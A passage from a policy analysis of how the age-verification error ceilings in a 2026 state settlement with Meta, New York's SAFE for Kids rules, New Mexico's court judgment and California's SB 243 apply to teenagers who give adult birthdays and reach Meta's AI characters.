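The agreement defines the miss rate as a share of "actual users" aged 13 to 17, which could include those who gave their real birthdays. If those teens count as correctly identified, the ceilings let Meta miss a much larger share of teens who claim to be adults. The table uses Ofcom's British figures for Instagram, where 19% of 13-to-15-year-olds and 17% of 16-to-17-year-olds had an adult age on their profile.

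| Age | Ceiling for Meta's own methods | Misses it would allow among teens with adult birthdays |
|---|---|---|
| 13 to 15 | 7%, then 5% | 37%, then 26% |
| 16 to 17 | 14%, then 10% | 82%, then 59% |

On this reading, the first-year limit of 14% for older teens requires very little. A service that accepted every stated birthday would miss 17% of these teens, so it would need to catch only three in every 17 who lied to meet the limit.

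Under a stricter reading, a tester could hide the typed birthdays and score the software only on its own predictions, because the ceilings apply to each "method" and the framework is meant to stop relying on typed birthdays. Meta would get no credit for teenagers who told the truth about their age. This seems closer to the purpose of the agreement, but it still averages over all teens, and those posing as adults are probably harder to detect than the rest. The tester's choice between the stricter and looser readings could matter more than the difference between 14% and 10%.

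#### What counts as circumvention

The error-rate ceilings exclude "method circumvention", such as a 15-year-old having her older sister take the selfie. The exclusion makes some sense because a vendor can't fairly be held responsible every time someone else takes the selfie, but these teenagers still reach the AI characters.

A second account is harder to classify. If a teenager opens one with a false birthday and the software finds too little activity to recognise her, Meta could call this circumvention, while a strict auditor could call it an ordinary miss. In the earlier example of 1,000 teens, the software missed 54 on their main accounts, and another 57 got back in through second accounts. Counting the second accounts as misses raises the miss rate from 5.4% to 11.1%.

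#### Several methods in a row

Each method has to meet its own error ceiling, but a teenager may go through more than one. Suppose Meta's software misses 14% of 16-to-17-year-olds, and a quarter of those it catches appeal with a selfie. If the selfie tool wrongly passes 10% of those who appeal, another 2.2% of the age group gets through, bringing the total to just over 16% even though both methods comply. The total rises as more flagged teens appeal, reaching almost 23% if all of them do.

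#### States and apps outside the agreement

Meta announced the pause worldwide, but the ceilings apply only in the settling states and territories. Roughly one American in six lives in Florida, Texas or New Mexico. Texas has its own agreement with Meta, which includes stricter age assurance, but ComplexDiscovery had found no published text by 29 August, so it is unclear whether the agreement contains any numbers. The judgment does not directly protect teenagers in countries such as India or Brazil.

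The agreement also covers only Instagram and Facebook, but AI characters are available on WhatsApp too, where Meta knows least about users' ages. Even on Instagram, the settlement's other terms don't clearly cover AI characters. The overnight block for teens leaves messaging open, and Instagram users open an AI character from the same menu they use to message a friend. If Meta ended the pause, a user it had identified as a teenager could presumably talk to a character at 2 a.m.

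#### The missing link to AI characters

The time limits, content rules and feature restrictions in Section II don't require Meta to keep teens away from AI characters. A company could correctly label every 15-year-old in Ohio, give them all a companion chatbot, and still meet the accuracy ceilings.

In return, the attorneys general released Meta from claims under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law on data about under-13s, and similar state laws, over data that Meta keeps solely to find and remove those children. This release doesn't settle the matter of chatbots either, because it has little to do with a 15-year-old's conversation with an AI character.

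The wider claims that the states settled are vaguer. The Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms* (2026) describes them as claims about addictive features, serious harm to young users and misleading statements about safety. Meta might argue that one of these covers a complaint about an AI character on Instagram. But Weiser evidently didn't think the settlement had resolved the issue. On the day he announced it, he called AI chatbots "a comparable concern", according to *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement* (Whitford and Miller, 2026).

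### If one label serves every feature

These doubts matter less if Meta uses a single age label for Teen Accounts and AI characters, as it probably does. The judgment would then affect the pause without mentioning it. Suppose Meta improves its software to meet the ceiling for 13-to-15-year-olds, and the software now recognises a 14-year-old in Ohio whom it had missed. She would move into a Teen Account and lose access to the characters at the same time.

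The effect could also spread beyond the settling states, because maintaining one good model is cheaper than maintaining a good one for Ohio and a worse one for Florida, and Meta already runs its Instagram system worldwide.

This reply is fairly convincing for Instagram and Facebook in the settling states, but less so elsewhere. Meta could meet the ceilings by asking more American users for selfies without changing its prediction software, which wouldn't help a teenager in India. The label also doesn't help with WhatsApp accounts that Meta can't connect to an Instagram profile.

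A single label also has a drawback for adults. If Meta lowers its threshold to satisfy the ceilings, it will put more adults into Teen Accounts by mistake, and the settlement's time limits will apply to them unless they win their appeals.

### New York's narrower age bands

New York has written its own accuracy limits into the rules for its SAFE for Kids Act, which restricts algorithmic feeds and overnight notifications for minors. The rules take effect on 25 January 2027, seven months before the settlement's first ceilings do. New York also joined the settlement, so Meta will have to meet both sets of limits there.

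New York divides minors into five age bands and allows a miss rate of 0.1% for children aged 7 and under, rising to 15% for 17-year-olds. The 15% limit can be stricter than the settlement's ceilings of 14% and, finally, 10%, because the settlement averages 16- and 17-year-olds together. A method that missed 2% of 16-year-olds and 18% of 17-year-olds would average 10% and meet the settlement's final ceiling. It would fail in New York, where better accuracy on 16-year-olds can't offset a miss rate above 15% for 17-year-olds.

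New York has one standard that excludes refusals and inconclusive results, and a second that counts inconclusive results under the same percentage limits. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, describes the rules as including inconclusive results in the false positive count. Suppose a tool judges 1,000 17-year-olds, calls 100 of them adults and 600 minors, and gives no clear answer for the other 300. Its miss rate is 14% if the tester ignores the unclear cases, which is low enough to pass, but 40% if every unclear case counts as a miss. Counting unclear cases makes it difficult for a vendor to look accurate by declining to judge anyone near 18.

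New York also requires services to detect 98% of attempts to circumvent a method, whereas the settlement sets no ceiling for circumvention and relies on general duties to discourage it. The 98% standard is demanding as written, but it will be less so in practice if testers try only the tricks they already know, such as holding a photograph up to the camera, and never open a second account.

Utah's law, which a court has blocked while the trade group NetChoice challenges it, would require 95% accuracy overall, a cruder measure. In the million-account example, 95% of the users who claim to be adults are adults, so a service that flagged nobody would meet that standard exactly.

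None of these American rules sets limits specifically for AI characters. New York's age bands are still the better model for the pause. They would show whether Meta was reliably catching 13-year-olds and making most of its mistakes with users close to 18, where mistakes are hardest to avoid and probably matter least.

### What New Mexico asked for and what it got

New Mexico took its own case to judgment instead of joining the settlement. In March 2026, a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law. In May, a judge held a separate trial on whether Meta had created a public nuisance and what the company should do about it.

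Before that second trial, the state asked for much stronger age checks than any American court had ordered. Meta would have had to block children under 13, delete their accounts and data, and link every minor's account to a guardian's, according to Fortune (2026). The state also wanted 99% accuracy in determining whether users were at least 13, not whether they were 18. The Washington Examiner's *Meta threatens to shut down apps in New Mexico* quotes Meta's reply that the demand would force it to either close its services in the state or "comply with impossible obligations".

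Whether 99% accuracy is impossible depends on the ages tested. Yoti claimed 99% accuracy for children aged 6 to 12 as a group, but no known method comes close to that for people within a few months of turning 13. Meta's objection was therefore overstated if the state meant an average over all ages, but probably right if it meant each age separately.

The court's judgment of 6 August did not adopt the 99% standard. *New Mexico Court Judgement* (2026), by AVPA, a trade association for companies that sell age checks, reports that the court instead ordered Meta to ask for proof of age from accounts that its own systems predict to be under 13, and to delete any that don't provide it within 30 days. Meta must also use "reasonable best efforts" to develop a better classifier for under-13s within two years.

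The order sets no minimum detection rate and requires no independent audit. As AVPA points out, Meta controls the threshold at which its systems flag an account, so it also controls how often it has to check a user's age. The court ordered no age checks at the boundary of 18, which is the one that matters for the pause.

The court relied mainly on COPPA, which it believed prevented it from ordering Meta to request personal data from children or track them passively, even to check their ages (Fortune, 2026). AVPA objects that COPPA protects children under 13 and does not prohibit checking whether someone is 15 or 25. AVPA's members would profit from more checks, but the objection has some merit, at least for users whom Meta already believes to be over 13. A system that searches every account will still process some younger children's data, which may be what worried the court. The judge wrote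 that the regulatory solutions lay with the executive and the legislature.

New Mexico got more on chatbots than the other states did. Citing testimony by Brian Levine, the First Judicial District Court included sexualised use of Meta's chatbots among the harmful kinds of engagement it described. According to Torrez, the state also won a ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot conversations. Weiser's description of the settlement's terms as "well beyond what any court has ordered" may be true of time limits and accuracy, but by Torrez's account it isn't true of chatbots.

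The settling states have numerical standards for recognising teens, but no rule about what a chatbot may say to them. New Mexico's ban covers chatbots without setting such a standard, so a 15-year-old in Santa Fe who claims to be 25 could go unprotected. If the ban applies whether or not Meta knows her age, every missed teen is a legal risk for the company, which could give it a stronger incentive to identify teens than a 14% ceiling would. If the ban applies only to users Meta believes are minors, it adds little protection for her. Meta has said it will appeal, so this question may take some time to resolve.

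### Laws that depend on what a company knows

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, imposes duties on chatbot operators when they know that a user is a minor. The operator must tell the minor that she is talking to AI, remind her at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling her to engage in sexual conduct. The law covers companion chatbots, broadly those that can sustain a humanlike relationship over many conversations, so it probably applies to many of Meta's AI characters.

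The law doesn't specify what probability counts as knowledge. Once Meta has moved a user into a Teen Account, it would struggle to argue that it didn't know the user was a teenager. It could more easily argue that a score of 30%, below its threshold, was only a suspicion. A company that sets a high threshold may therefore have fewer legal duties and fewer complaints from adults, while the teenagers it misses lose both the law's protection and the company's own.

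Other states may go further. Gioino reported that in August Torrez was drafting a bill to extend New Mexico's child-safety protections to AI chatbots. If legislators want such a law to protect teenagers who give adult birthdays, they will have to specify how hard a company must look for them and how many adults it may restrict by mistake.
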